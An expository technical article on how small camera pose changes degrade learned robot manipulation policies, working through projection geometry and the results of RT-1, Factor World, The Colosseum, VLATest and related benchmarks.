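# How camera viewpoint shifts affect visuomotor and vision-language-action robot policies

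## What changes in the image when a camera moves

A visuomotor policy is a learned controller that maps camera images, often with readings of the robot's joints, directly to robot actions. These policies often fail when a camera is shifted a few centimetres or rotated a few degrees from its training position, even though the robot, the objects and the task are the same. A camera's position and orientation relative to the robot's base are its extrinsics, and a difference in extrinsics between training and use is a viewpoint shift. A bump, a careless remount or a bracket that slowly loosens can cause one.

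Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, a computer records the camera images and the commands, and training then adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded observation comes close to the recorded command. The plainest version is behavioural cloning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, use an objective that for a single task comes down to

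$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o_t,a_t)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the demonstrated action and $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the mismatch. Nothing in this expression rewards coping with another camera pose. If every demonstration in $D$ comes from one pose, a policy that works only from that pose can score exactly as well as one that would work from anywhere.

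A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a visuomotor policy that takes its task as a written instruction and is built on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on large collections of images and text. VLAs are usually trained on robot data in two stages, first pretraining on a large mixed dataset and then fine-tuning on demonstrations from the target robot and tasks. The two stages can differ a lot in how many viewpoints they contain. *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,417 third-person viewpoints in DROID, the robot dataset it uses for pretraining, whereas the demonstrations for fine-tuning may all come from a single camera position.

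Robots commonly use two kinds of camera. A third-person camera views the robot and workspace from outside, and a wrist camera sits on the robot's hand and moves with it. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of VLAs under camera changes, defines the input of such a policy as a third-person image, a wrist image, the joint configuration and the instruction. When somebody knocks the third-person camera, only the third-person image changes.

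The correct output does not change either, and this is the core of the problem. Robot datasets usually express actions in the robot's base frame, a coordinate system attached to the robot's base: the gripper should go 4 cm forward and 2 cm down, say. Zhang and colleagues set out the algebra. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be $4\times4$ matrices for the gripper's pose now and a moment later. The action is $A = P_2P_1^{-1}$, and the camera appears nowhere in it. What the camera records depends on $TP_1$ and $TP_2$, where $T$ is the matrix form of the extrinsics. To get from picture to action, a policy therefore has to undo $T$, which it normally never receives as an input. With one training camera $T$ is a constant, so the network can simply absorb it into its weights. After a viewpoint shift the right action is still $A$, nearly every pixel is different, and the absorbed $T$ is wrong. (Zhang and colleagues'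 own remedy is to express actions in the camera's frame instead.)

### How far the pixels move

The pinhole model, which treats a camera as a single point that light rays pass through, gives the size of the change. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ in the camera's coordinates, with $Z$ the distance along the viewing direction, lands at the pixel

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_y$$

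where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_x, c_y)$ is the image centre. (Some cameras need separate focal lengths for the two directions.) The division by $Z$ is why distant things look small, and it will matter again below.

Vision networks commonly take images 224 pixels wide, and the LIBERO training camera in Lyu and colleagues' tests has a 45° field of view. The focal length is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view, which for these values gives $f = 112/\tan 22.5° \approx 270$ pixels. If the camera slides sideways by a distance $d$ without turning, a point at depth $Z$ shifts by $fd/Z$ pixels. If the camera turns by an angle $\theta$ without sliding, a point at the image centre shifts by $f\tan\theta$ pixels, whatever its depth.

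These pixel shifts convert into centimetres if we make the crude assumption that the policy still maps pixels to positions using the old extrinsics and has the correct object depth $Z$. A shift of $\Delta u$ pixels then looks like the object has moved by $\Delta u\,Z/f$. The numbers below are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

| Camera movement | Pixel shift, point 1 m away | Pixel shift, point 0.7 m away | Apparent object displacement at 1 m | Apparent object displacement at 0.7 m |
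|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm sideways | 8 | 12 | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 2° turn | 9 | 9 | 3.5 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 10° turn | 48 | 48 | 18 cm | 12 cm |

A person might not notice that a camera on a tripod had turned two degrees, but by this estimate the turn is about as harmful as a 3 cm slide.

Liu and colleagues print the scene file for one LIBERO task, in which the robot opens a drawer and puts a bowl in it. If the file's coordinates are in metres, the bowl starts within 2.5 cm of a nominal point along each axis of the table, and a plate stands about 25 cm away. An apparent displacement of 3 cm along either axis would therefore make a bowl at the nominal point appear outside the task's range of starting positions, and 18 cm is most of the distance to the plate.

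The assumption behind the table is probably too harsh for some policies. A learned policy contains no explicit conversion from pixels to positions, and it could steer by the gap between gripper and object in the image, since both shift together when the camera moves. Suppose the gripper is 0.9 m from the camera, above an object 1 m from the camera. Sliding the camera 3 cm sideways shifts the gripper by 9.0 pixels in the image and the object by 8.1, so the gap changes by about one pixel, or 3 mm at the object's distance. The same camera movement can therefore cause an error of 3 cm or 3 mm, depending on which cue the policy learned to use, and geometry alone can't determine which one that is. Lyu and colleagues found that the errors of real policies lie mainly in the size of the step, so they don't look like a simple sideways miss either.

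Liu and colleagues mapped the image regions a policy depends on by blurring small patches of the input one at a time and measuring how much the network's internal representation changed. The policies they examined depended more on the robot arm and the target area than on the object to be grasped, and sometimes on blank stretches of table. Liu and colleagues attributed this to spurious correlations between irrelevant features and actions. A patch of bare table is a useful cue only while the camera stays fixed. The policies were small 2023 networks with no robot pretraining, so the finding may not carry over to current VLAs.

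### Rotation in place and translation

In the table, turning the camera shifts points at both depths by the same amount (9 or 48 pixels), while sliding it shifts the nearer point further. This depth-dependent shift, called parallax, determines whether a 2D image transformation can correct the image.

A chapter of an MIT course book, *Manual panorama stitching from multiple views*, gives the argument in terms of viewing rays. A pixel does not correspond to one point in the world. It corresponds to a whole ray of them, $t\,(x, y, 1)$ for every depth $t$. Turning the camera about its optical centre multiplies the ray by a rotation matrix $R$, which gives $t\,R(x,y,1)$. Projection then divides by the third coordinate, and $t$ cancels. Every point on the ray lands on the same new pixel, near or far, so one fixed rule relates the old image to the new one:

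$$\mathbf{x}' \simeq K R K^{-1}\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the old and new pixel positions, each with a 1 appended, $K$ is the matrix that holds the focal length and image centre, and $\simeq$ means equal after both sides are scaled so that their last entry is 1. This map is a homography, a flat warp that keeps straight lines straight. Inverting it undoes the rotation without any knowledge of the scene. Only the part of the image that has left the frame is lost, which for a 10° turn with the 45° lens is a strip a little under a quarter of the image wide.

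If the camera's optical centre also moves, by a vector $\mathbf{s}$, the ray becomes $t\,R(x,y,1) + \mathbf{s}$, and dividing by the third coordinate no longer removes $t$. A pixel's new position therefore depends on how far away its point is. According to the textbook chapter *Homographies*, mapping one image onto the other in the general case requires the 3D location of each point as well as the relative rotation and translation of the cameras.

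Cameras moved in robot tests often both translate and rotate, because the experimenter re-aims the camera at the workspace after moving it. Suppose a camera circles by 10° around a point 1 m in front of it, keeping that point centred in the image. One small object sits 20 cm in front of the central point and another 20 cm behind it, both on the old line of sight. From the old pose, the two fall on the same pixel and the near object hides the far one. From the new pose, the near object appears about 12 pixels to one side of the centre and the far one about 8 pixels to the other, so they are now 20 pixels apart and the camera sees a surface that was hidden before. Warping the old image cannot produce that surface, nor can warping the new image restore whatever the move has hidden.

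If everything in view lies in one plane, a homography relates any two views of it, even after the camera translates. A tabletop is nearly a plane, but the robot's arm and the objects it has to reach stand above the table. In simulation, Lyu and colleagues warped each image from the moved camera back to the training view, using a homography computed from the true camera poses for a single plane. On one LIBERO suite, three of four policies had lower success rates on the warped images than on the uncorrected ones, though for one of the three the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

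Warping an image using depth corrects for parallax but leaves holes. When Lyu and colleagues moved each pixel according to its estimated depth, the pixels from the moved camera covered 70% of the training view on average, and 59% when the estimated rotation exceeded 30°. Some of the missing area was outside the moved camera's frame, and some was hidden behind an object or the arm.

Changing the lens alters the focal length $f$ but not the extrinsics. In the example, narrowing the field of view from 45° to 35° raises $f$ from 270 to about 355 pixels and magnifies the image around its centre.

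### The standard test and LIBERO

Nearly all the evidence on viewpoint shifts comes from one experimental design. Researchers train a policy on demonstrations from one camera pose, or take a published policy trained that way, and freeze its weights. They run it with the camera in its training pose to get a baseline, then move the camera by a known amount and run the same tasks again. Each time, they measure the success rate, which is the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. The effect of the shift is the drop in that rate, in percentage points.

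Checking a policy's predictions against recorded actions is faster than counting completed tasks, but it can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training method with the lowest behavioural-cloning loss sometimes had a poor success rate, while a method with a higher loss did better. Errors compound as the robot moves, because each slightly wrong action leads to a state a little further from those in the demonstrations. A viewpoint shift adds error to every image, so its full effect appears only when the policy controls the robot and must act from the states its earlier mistakes led to.

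With few attempts, such a test can detect only large differences in success rate. At a true success rate of 50%, twenty attempts give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and a hundred give 5. Simulation makes large numbers of attempts practical, whereas on a physical robot somebody has to reset the table by hand each time. Simulation also lets researchers place the camera exactly and replay the same starting arrangement of objects from the old and new poses, so paired attempts differ only in the camera.

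LIBERO has become a common setting for these tests, although Liu and colleagues built it to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps and reuses what it has learned. It contains 130 tasks for a simulated arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. Each task's goal is a logical condition, for instance that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it, so the simulator can score an attempt without a human judge.

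Work on VLAs mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each. In every Spatial task, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart. In Object, the robot picks up and places a different item in each task. Goal keeps the objects and their layout the same and varies what the robot should do with them. Long has longer tasks that mix all of these demands.

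Current policies do very well when the camera is in its training pose. Three of the four VLAs that Lyu and colleagues tested each completed more than 92% of 400 attempts. The standard version of LIBERO keeps the third-person camera at the same pose for training and testing, so a policy can score this high even if its weights encode that pose.

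## RT-1 and Factor World: the 2023 ranking of environment shifts

Showing that policies are unusually sensitive to camera moves requires comparing those moves with other changes, such as new lighting or a different tablecloth. In *KitchenShift* (2021), Xing, Gupta and colleagues found that imitation policies in a simulated kitchen coped poorly with changes in both lighting and camera view. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Xie, Lee and colleagues changed one feature of the scene at a time, on a physical robot and in simulation, and compared how much each change reduced success. Theirs was the first controlled ranking of this kind, and on the physical robot, new camera poses reduced success the most.

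### The trials on the physical robot

The robot had a wheeled base, a seven-jointed arm, a two-finger gripper and cameras built into its head. It ran RT-1, a 2022 transformer network that takes the six most recent camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of the arm and base. RT-1's image network starts from weights pretrained on labelled photographs, but RT-1 is not built on a vision-language model, so it is a visuomotor policy and not a VLA.

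The training data consisted of more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, with over 100 objects, three tables and three locations. The robot's head kept the same orientation in every demonstration, while its base started from a randomized position. The cameras' positions relative to the tables therefore varied, but their extrinsics relative to the robot hardly did, so the network could still encode those extrinsics in its weights.

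For the test, the robot had to pick up six named objects from a cabinet top with an acrylic wall behind it. Xie and colleagues covered the wall with patterned paper to make new backgrounds, and laid the same paper on the cabinet top to make new table textures. They altered the lighting with coloured LED lamps, swapped the distractors (objects the robot should ignore), and turned the robot's head to move the camera. Each new version of a change got two trials on each of the six tasks, which makes 12 trials per version. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of trials under that protocol:

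| Change | New versions | Success rate | Successes implied | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.7% | 11 of 12 | – |
| Background | 3 | 88.9% | 32 of 36 | 2.8 |
| Lighting | 2 | 83.3% | 20 of 24 | 8.3 |
| Distractors | 3 | 80.6% | 29 of 36 | 11.1 |
| Table texture | 3 | 52.8% | 19 of 36 | 38.9 |
| Head camera turned | 2 | 45.8% | 11 of 24 | 45.8 |

The table supports two groups, but it does not support an order within them. Between the turned camera and the new table textures the difference is 7 points, with a standard error of about 13. Two more successes with the turned camera would have put it ahead of table texture. The gap between the turned camera and the distractors is 35 points, nearly three standard errors, so that one is unlikely to be luck. (The calculation treats trials as independent, which is generous when only two camera poses lie behind the camera figure.)

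Xie and colleagues show the view from the original head pose and from the two new ones, but they don't report how far the head turned, either in the paper or on their later project page. The 45.8% therefore can't be converted into a loss per degree or compared with later tests that measured the movement. The missing angle also weakens the ranking, because the measured effect of a change depends partly on how large a change the experimenter chose. A smaller turn might have reduced performance less than the patterned paper did.

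The training data matter too. Performance fell 3 points when the paper was on the wall and 39 when the same paper was on the table. Xie and colleagues suggest that new backgrounds were easy because the demonstrations already included many backgrounds. The demonstrations had only three tables and one head pose, and the policy did worst when the table or head pose changed. If so, the ranking largely reflects which factors varied little in the dataset.

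Later evidence fits that reading. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports real-robot tests of VLAs trained on simulated data, starting from a scene with a white background and no distractors on the table. Adding distractors reduced performance the most, though they had been a mild problem for RT-1, and changing the lighting reduced it the least. The tests did not include camera changes, so they provide no evidence about the bottom of the 2023 list, but the order of the other changes evidently does not carry over from one policy and dataset to another.

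### A repeat in simulation

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, ran many more trials per condition, which helps to separate the effect of changing the camera from that of changing the table. They built simulated versions of real robot set-ups and checked that policies trained on real data scored similarly in simulation and on the real robots. They also tested two RT-1 policies under shifts modelled on those of Xie and colleagues, with 75 attempts per condition at picking up a coke can and 60 at moving one object near another.

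| Task and policy | Unshifted | Plain new table colour | Patterned table | Camera tilted lower | Camera tilted higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke can, policy 1 | 92.0% | 86.7% | 74.7% | 5.3% | 28.0% |
| Coke can, policy 2 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 49.3% | 26.7% | 10.7% |
| Move near, policy 1 | 46.7% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Move near, policy 2 | 38.3% | 45.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |

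On the coke can task, tilting the camera made the first policy fail almost every time, and no table covering did nearly as much damage. On the second task, the patterned table was about as bad as the camera change. For policy 2, the patterned table was the worst condition on that task, though by only four or five attempts. So camera changes were clearly the most damaging on only one of the two tasks, even with the same robot and the same policies.

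The measured effect of a shift also depends on which variant is tested. Li and colleagues report that, on the real robot, plain new table colours lowered performance by 4% on average and patterned ones by 25%. An experimenter who tested only plain colours would have ranked table texture among the harmless changes.

This confirmation is only partly independent, because Li and colleagues reuse the 2023 results for the real-robot side of their comparison. The two papers also disagree about which policy produced the success rates in the first table. Xie and colleagues attribute them to a policy trained with two kinds of image augmentation (random alterations of the training images), while Li and colleagues list the same drops under a policy trained without augmentation. Neither paper shows which label is right. For the other policy, Li and colleagues list a change of 37.5 points for the camera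 and 16.7 for table texture, so the camera was the most damaging shift on the real robot whichever label is correct.

### Factor World

Factor World, the simulated half of the 2023 study, contains 19 tasks and lets experimenters vary 11 features of the scene. Xie and colleagues used three of the tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins, opening a door) and seven of the features. The policies were small convolutional networks that took images only 84 pixels wide as input and were trained by behavioural cloning on scripted demonstrations.

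Xie and colleagues measure the damage as a generalization gap. If $P_T$ is the success rate in the training environments and $P_F$ the success rate after a change to feature $F$ alone, the gap is

$$P_T - P_F .$$

A gap of 0.4 means that the change lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points. Unlike in the standard test with a single camera pose, each policy here trains on between 5 and 100 environments, each a random draw of all the features at once, including camera pose. The gap therefore measures how a policy that has already seen several camera poses does on 100 new ones.

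The result broadly agrees with the one from the real robot. New camera poses and table textures were hard, and distractors and lighting were easier. But new camera poses roughly tied with new object textures as the hardest change. Moving the table was as hard as changing its texture. New backgrounds were the easiest change on the real robot, but they were harder than distractors and lighting here, where the training data did not have especially varied backgrounds.

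The camera movements were small. In the narrowest setting, the camera's position varied by up to 2.5 cm in either direction along each axis, beside a table measuring 70 by 40 cm. When Xie and colleagues widened this range to 5 and 7.5 cm, the generalization gap roughly doubled. The training and test poses came from the same range each time, so the policies were failing at camera positions within the range they had trained on. Testing at poses progressively farther from a single training pose requires more generalization.

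The "camera position" feature also varied the camera's orientation. The listed ranges include the four components of the quaternion that encodes the camera's rotation, each changed by up to 0.025, 0.05 or 0.075. For a unit quaternion, a change of 0.025 in one component turns the camera by up to about 3°, and a change of 0.075 by up to about 9°. Turns of that size can do as much harm as the changes in position, so rotation may have caused much of the damage, and the doubling can't be attributed to the change in position alone.

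More varied training data closed most of the gap. With 5 training environments, the largest gap for any feature was about 0.4, and with 100, every gap was below 0.1. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same (2,000 for the block-to-goal task and 1,000 for each of the others), so the improvement came from variety. In the block-to-goal task, each environment went from 400 demonstrations to 20. Success in the training environments fell slightly as more were added, which by itself shrinks the gap, but success in the changed environments also increased. Xie and colleagues suspected that larger networks would fit the varied data better.

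### Two changes at once

A real move to another room changes the camera, the table and the light together. Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs of changes do not compound: a policy facing two changes does about as well as it does facing the harder one alone. They compared the success rate under both changes, $P_{A+B}$, with the lower of the two single rates:

$$\frac{P_{A+B} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}$$

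In Factor World, for 16 of the 21 pairs of environment changes, the success rate with both changes was within 6% (in relative terms) of the success rate with the harder change alone. Some of the remaining pairs, such as new lighting with new distractors, were easier than the harder change alone.

However, the measure can miss compounding when one of the changes is mild. If two changes compound, each removing its own share of the successes, then $P_{A+B} = P_A P_B / P_T$. When $A$ is the harder change, the formula reduces to $P_B/P_T - 1$. A change $B$ that removes 5% of the successes then gives −5%, which is inside the band even though the damage compounded in full. Many of the gaps in Factor World are small, so a value near zero is weak evidence against compounding.

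The real-robot trials don't show whether combined shifts compound either. With new table textures and new distractors together, the policy succeeded in 18 of 36 trials (50.0%). The expected count was 19 without compounding, the same as for new table textures alone, and about 17 with full compounding. The other real-robot pair, table texture and background, had a 55.6% success rate. Neither pair involved the camera. Tests of VLAs on LIBERO-Plus, a later benchmark derived from LIBERO, found that combined changes do compound.

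*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with three of the same authors, tests whether a policy trained on a camera pose and a table texture separately can handle them together. It uses five features of Factor World, including the camera, with ten values each. Covering every combination of two features requires 100 scenes. Twenty changes of scene are enough to show each value at least once, and on the block-moving task, policies trained that way came close to those trained on all 100 combinations. Policies whose training data varied only one of the two features did poorly on most pairs. With all five features varying at once, success was lower overall. At least in simulation, then, including varied cameras need not multiply the work of collecting data, but the training data does have to include them.

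### What helped and what didn't

Random cropping is the simplest remedy that Xie and colleagues tried. During training, it cuts a slightly different window out of each image and leaves the recorded action unchanged. On the real robot, it helped most with new camera poses and new table textures.

Geometry explains the first of these. Moving the crop window shifts every part of the image by the same number of pixels, much as a small turn of the camera does. The network therefore trains on images resembling those from a slightly turned camera, paired with actions that are still correct, which penalises reliance on exact pixel positions.

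In Factor World, the crops shifted the image by up to 4 pixels out of 84. That equals a camera turn of just over 2° if the lens has a 45° field of view (an assumption, since the lens isn't specified). A 10° turn would shift the image by about 18 pixels, far more than the crops do. Crops also produce no parallax, so they imitate a sliding camera poorly. They suit the head-turn test well because turning the head mostly rotates the camera rather than sliding it. This doesn't explain why the crops helped with table textures, a benefit that Xie and colleagues say surprised them.

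Robot data from other tasks helped too. Of the demonstrations, 35.2% came from the same setting as the picking tests. The rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge or working a cereal dispenser. A policy trained without this other data did about as well in the unchanged scene but worse under the shifts. Xie and colleagues then cut the full mixture down to the size of the picking-only set, roughly 40,000 demonstrations. A policy trained on this smaller mixture was comparable to the picking-only policy on most changes, despite having far fewer picking demonstrations. New distractors were the main exception, with 75.0% for picking-only data and 44.4% for the mixture.

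The robot's head never turned in any of these demonstrations, so the other tasks added no new camera orientations. Any help they gave with the turned camera must have been indirect, perhaps by making the policy depend less on how one particular scene looked. Later experiments used far larger robot datasets.

Pretrained image representations did not help much. Xie and colleagues replaced the small network's image processing with R3M, which was trained on videos of people, or with CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. Both gave good success rates in the training environments but much lower ones outside them. R3M did badly on most changes except new distractors. CLIP did about as well as a network trained from scratch, and better on new object textures. Neither was trained on robot data, so their training did not cover how a camera's pose relates to a robot's base.

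Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern on a real arm that had to put a fork in a container under unfamiliar combinations of table, fork and position, again without camera changes. The policy succeeded in 2 of 27 settings with R3M's weights frozen, and in none with VC-1, another pretrained image representation. A policy trained from scratch succeeded in 5, and one that was also trained on an existing robot dataset succeeded in 15.

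## The Colosseum and VLATest: camera changes in two simulated test suites

All the policies that Xie and colleagues ranked worked from 2D images. Two simulated test suites from 2024 compared camera pose with other changes for a wider set of policies, and their rankings conflict. Moving the cameras hardly affected the two most successful policies in The Colosseum, but in VLATest it hurt performance more than changing the lighting did.

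### The Colosseum

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh et al., 2024) adds 14 kinds of change to 20 tasks from RLBench, an existing simulated benchmark. The changes cover the colour, texture and size of objects, the table, the background, the light, distractors, friction, mass and camera pose. Four policies trained on 100 demonstrations per task with none of these changes, and a fifth needed no training. All five attempted each task 25 times under each change.

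The camera change alters the poses of three external cameras and leaves a fourth camera unchanged. Each of the three moves by up to 0.1 along each axis and rotates by up to 0.05 about each axis. Pumacay and colleagues don't give units, but if they are metres and radians, the limits are 10 cm and 2.9°.

Two of the policies pass 2D camera images through a frozen pretrained network, either R3M or the similar MVP, and train only a small network on top. PerAct and RVT also use depth images. PerAct divides a cubic metre of workspace into 1 cm cells and records which are occupied and in what colour. RVT builds a cloud of coloured 3D points and renders it from its own virtual cameras. The fifth policy, VoxPoser, uses a language model to write code that maps out where the arm should go.

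Pumacay and colleagues report that single changes lowered success by 30 to 50%, and all changes together by at least 75%. These are relative losses, not percentage points. They name distractors, object colour and lighting as the most damaging changes. Averaging their per-task results over all 20 tasks gives these success rates for the camera change:

| Policy | Input | Unshifted | Cameras moved |
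|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 3D grid | 34.5% | 36.3% |
| RVT | Redrawn 3D points | 43.6% | 42.2% |
| VoxPoser | 3D maps | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| MVP | Flat images | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| R3M | Flat images | 2.9% | 0.8% |

Each average covers about 500 attempts, so for PerAct and RVT a difference between two of them has a standard error of about 3 points. Neither policy shows a measurable loss from the camera change. Several other changes did hurt them:

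| Change | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Colour of the handled object | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Light colour | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Table colour | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Table texture | 23.2% | 45.2% |
| Background texture | 33.5% | 46.4% |
| Camera pose | 36.3% | 42.2% |

Success rates on some single tasks changed much more than the averages. RVT's success at moving a coat hanger fell from 80% to zero when the cameras moved, but it also fell to zero under new light or table colours, so that skill seems to have been fragile in general. PerAct's success at opening the drawer rose from 28% to 76% when the cameras moved. Pumacay and colleagues trained each policy only once, and a second training run might well have produced different changes.

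### Why the true camera pose could protect a policy

Pumacay and colleagues attribute the robustness of PerAct and RVT to the fact that neither learns directly from the captured view. The geometry supports this, on one condition. Take a pixel $\mathbf{x}$ (with a 1 appended) whose depth is $Z$. With the camera matrix $K$ and the extrinsics $T$ from earlier, the point it shows lies at

$$\mathbf{p} = T^{-1}\big(Z\,K^{-1}\mathbf{x}\big)$$

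in the robot's base frame (a further 1 has to follow the three coordinates before $T^{-1}$ applies). When the camera moves, its extrinsics become $T'$, and the same point lands on another pixel at another depth. Applying $T'^{-1}$ to the new values gives the same $\mathbf{p}$. The policy therefore sees the bowl where it always was, and only the set of visible surfaces changes.

Reconstruction corrects for a camera change only if the system knows $T'$. If it goes on using $T$, it places the point at $T^{-1}T'\mathbf{p}$, which displaces everything that camera sees as one rigid block. A 10 cm slide would put a bowl ten PerAct cells away from its true position, and a 2.9° turn would add about 5 cm of error for a bowl 1 m from the camera. A simulator can supply $T'$ exactly, but on a physical robot somebody has to measure it. In their real-robot trials of PerAct, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated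 the front camera at each of two new positions, so their results apply to a camera that someone has moved and recalibrated. Reconstruction may offer no protection if somebody knocks the camera without noticing.

The Colosseum doesn't settle whether camera changes hurt flat-image policies more. Pumacay and colleagues list camera pose among the most damaging changes for the flat-image pair, but those policies almost never succeeded even before the camera moved. R3M fell from about 15 successes in 500 attempts to 4, and MVP from 17 to 13. The two kinds of policy also differ in many ways besides their input, including how much of the network was trained.

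### A comparison without the floor effect

*Benchmarking View-Invariance*, an undated student report from Brown University, makes a fairer comparison. It tests diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The policies share the same action network but process camera input differently. One version processes flat images with DINOv3, a pretrained image network. Another uses a point cloud computed from images, depth and the camera's extrinsics. Both stack blocks in every attempt when the camera is not shifted.

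The external camera rotates around the scene by up to 10° at the easy level, 10 to 25° at the medium level and 25 to 45° at the hard level. The easy level also rolls the camera by up to 5°. The medium and hard levels roll it further and change its distance and height by up to 0.1 (presumably metres). Each figure for a shifted view comes from 200 attempts, covering 20 starting arrangements, each tried with five views and two saved versions of the policy.

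| Block-stacking policy | Unshifted | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images | 100% | 59% | 7% | 0% |
| Point cloud | 100% | 88% | 74.5% | 69% |
| Ordinary images, trained on views from the hard range | 95% | 83% | 62% | 90% |

Reconstruction has a clear advantage here, but the point-cloud policy still lost 31 points at the hard level despite exact calibration. This is probably because a cloud from one external camera and a wrist camera covers only the surfaces visible to them, and a camera 45° further around captures other sides of the blocks. On an easier task, lifting a single object, the point-cloud policy succeeded in at least 99.5% of attempts at every level.

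The policy in the last row of the table complicates the case for 3D. It had no depth or camera pose, but it trained on simulated views drawn from the hard range and did better there than the point-cloud policy, so flat images contain enough information for the task. It did worse at the medium level, where the poses lie between the hard views on either side of the original camera. Evidently, a policy trained on large camera shifts to the left and right can still fail at the smaller shifts in between.

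The experiment also can't separate the value of depth from the value of the extrinsics, because the point-cloud policy gets both.

### VLATest

In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the ManiSkill2 simulator to test seven published policies that use 2D images. They call all seven VLAs, but only OpenVLA, from June 2024, contains a large pretrained language model with a matching image encoder. The others are three versions of RT-1 trained for different numbers of steps; RT-1-X, a version trained on data from 22 kinds of robot; and two sizes of Octo, also trained on data from many robots.

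The suite generates random scenes for four tasks: picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it into another. Each policy attempted 1,000 scenes per task with the normal camera and light. Success was low, averaging 12.8% for picking up an object and 0.5% for putting one into another. Wang and colleagues then repeated each of the 1,434 successful attempts three times with the camera moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5° about each axis. In a separate test, they multiplied or divided the light intensity by up to 20.

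| Policy | Parameters | Scenes solved at first | Still solved, camera moved | Still solved, light changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 1,000 steps | 35 million | 21 | 23.8% | 70.0% |
| RT-1, 58,000 steps | 35 million | 391 | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| RT-1, 400,000 steps | 35 million | 444 | 45.6% | 58.8% |
| RT-1-X | 35 million | 279 | 20.4% | 56.6% |
| Octo-small | 27 million | 54 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Octo-base | 93 million | 28 | 9.6% | 19.3% |
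| OpenVLA | 7.6 billion | 217 | 31.3% | 77.9% |
| All | – | 1,434 | 34.0% | 61.3% |

(For RT-1 at 58,000 steps, the published total of 491 solved scenes is a misprint. The counts for the separate tasks add up to 391, and the percentages above use that number.)

All seven policies still solved fewer of the scenes they had previously solved after the camera change than after the lighting change. Model size doesn't explain which policies handled the camera change best, since OpenVLA has about 200 times as many parameters as the best RT-1 but still solved a smaller share of its scenes. Wang and colleagues suggest that Octo did badly because it trained on only about 65,000 demonstrations, while the others trained on 130,000 or more. That can't be the whole explanation, because RT-1-X trained on more demonstrations than RT-1 but still solved less than half the share that the best RT-1 did.

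The gap between camera and lighting changes comes mostly from the task of moving one object near another, where the policies still solved 27% of their scenes with the camera moved and 95% with the lighting changed. In the task of picking up an object, the shares were 41% and 45%.

Re-running only the successes can make any change look harmful, because some of those successes were lucky and wouldn't repeat even in an identical scene. But if a policy still solves 95% of those scenes on the second task after a large change of light, luck can't account for much of the camera loss on that task. The method leaves out any scene that a policy failed at first but would have solved from the new camera pose. The figures are therefore not drops in success rate, and they overstate the net loss if such scenes exist.

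### How the ranges affect the ranking

The Colosseum moves the camera farther than VLATest does but rotates it less. The pixel figures below are illustrative and assume the 224-pixel image and 45° lens from the earlier example, with a point 1 m away.

| | The Colosseum | VLATest |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along one axis | up to 10 cm | up to 5 cm |
| Largest total movement | 17 cm | 5 cm |
| Turn about each axis | up to 2.9° | up to 5° |
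| Pixel shift from the largest sideways slide | 27 | 14 |
| Pixel shift from the largest turn | 14 | 24 |

If the camera's slide and turn shift the image in the same direction, the total shift is about 40 pixels in The Colosseum and 37 in VLATest. The difference in range therefore poorly explains why camera pose ranks so low in one suite and so high in the other. The kind of policy explains it better, since PerAct and RVT rebuild the scene in 3D and none of the seven policies in VLATest does.

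Within a suite, however, the ranking of changes by how much they hurt performance can depend on the ranges chosen, as with the plain and patterned tables in the RT-1 tests. Wang and colleagues found that even when the light was less than 2.5 times its normal intensity, the policies succeeded in only about 70% of the scenes they had originally solved. Above 8 times, they succeeded in about 40%, close to the 34% for the camera change.

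The range of camera movement also matters. The block-stacking policy that used 2D images lost 41 points at the easy level and 93 at the medium level. LIBERO-Plus moves its camera further than either suite here, which alone raises camera pose in the ranking.

### Later policies and a successor suite

Newer policies have outperformed PerAct and RVT on The Colosseum. *Cortical Policy* (2026) reports the best result in 9 of 14 test settings and an average 9.4% higher than that of RVT-2, RVT's successor. *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average of 47.5% across changes, up from 35.6% for the previous best policy in its comparison.

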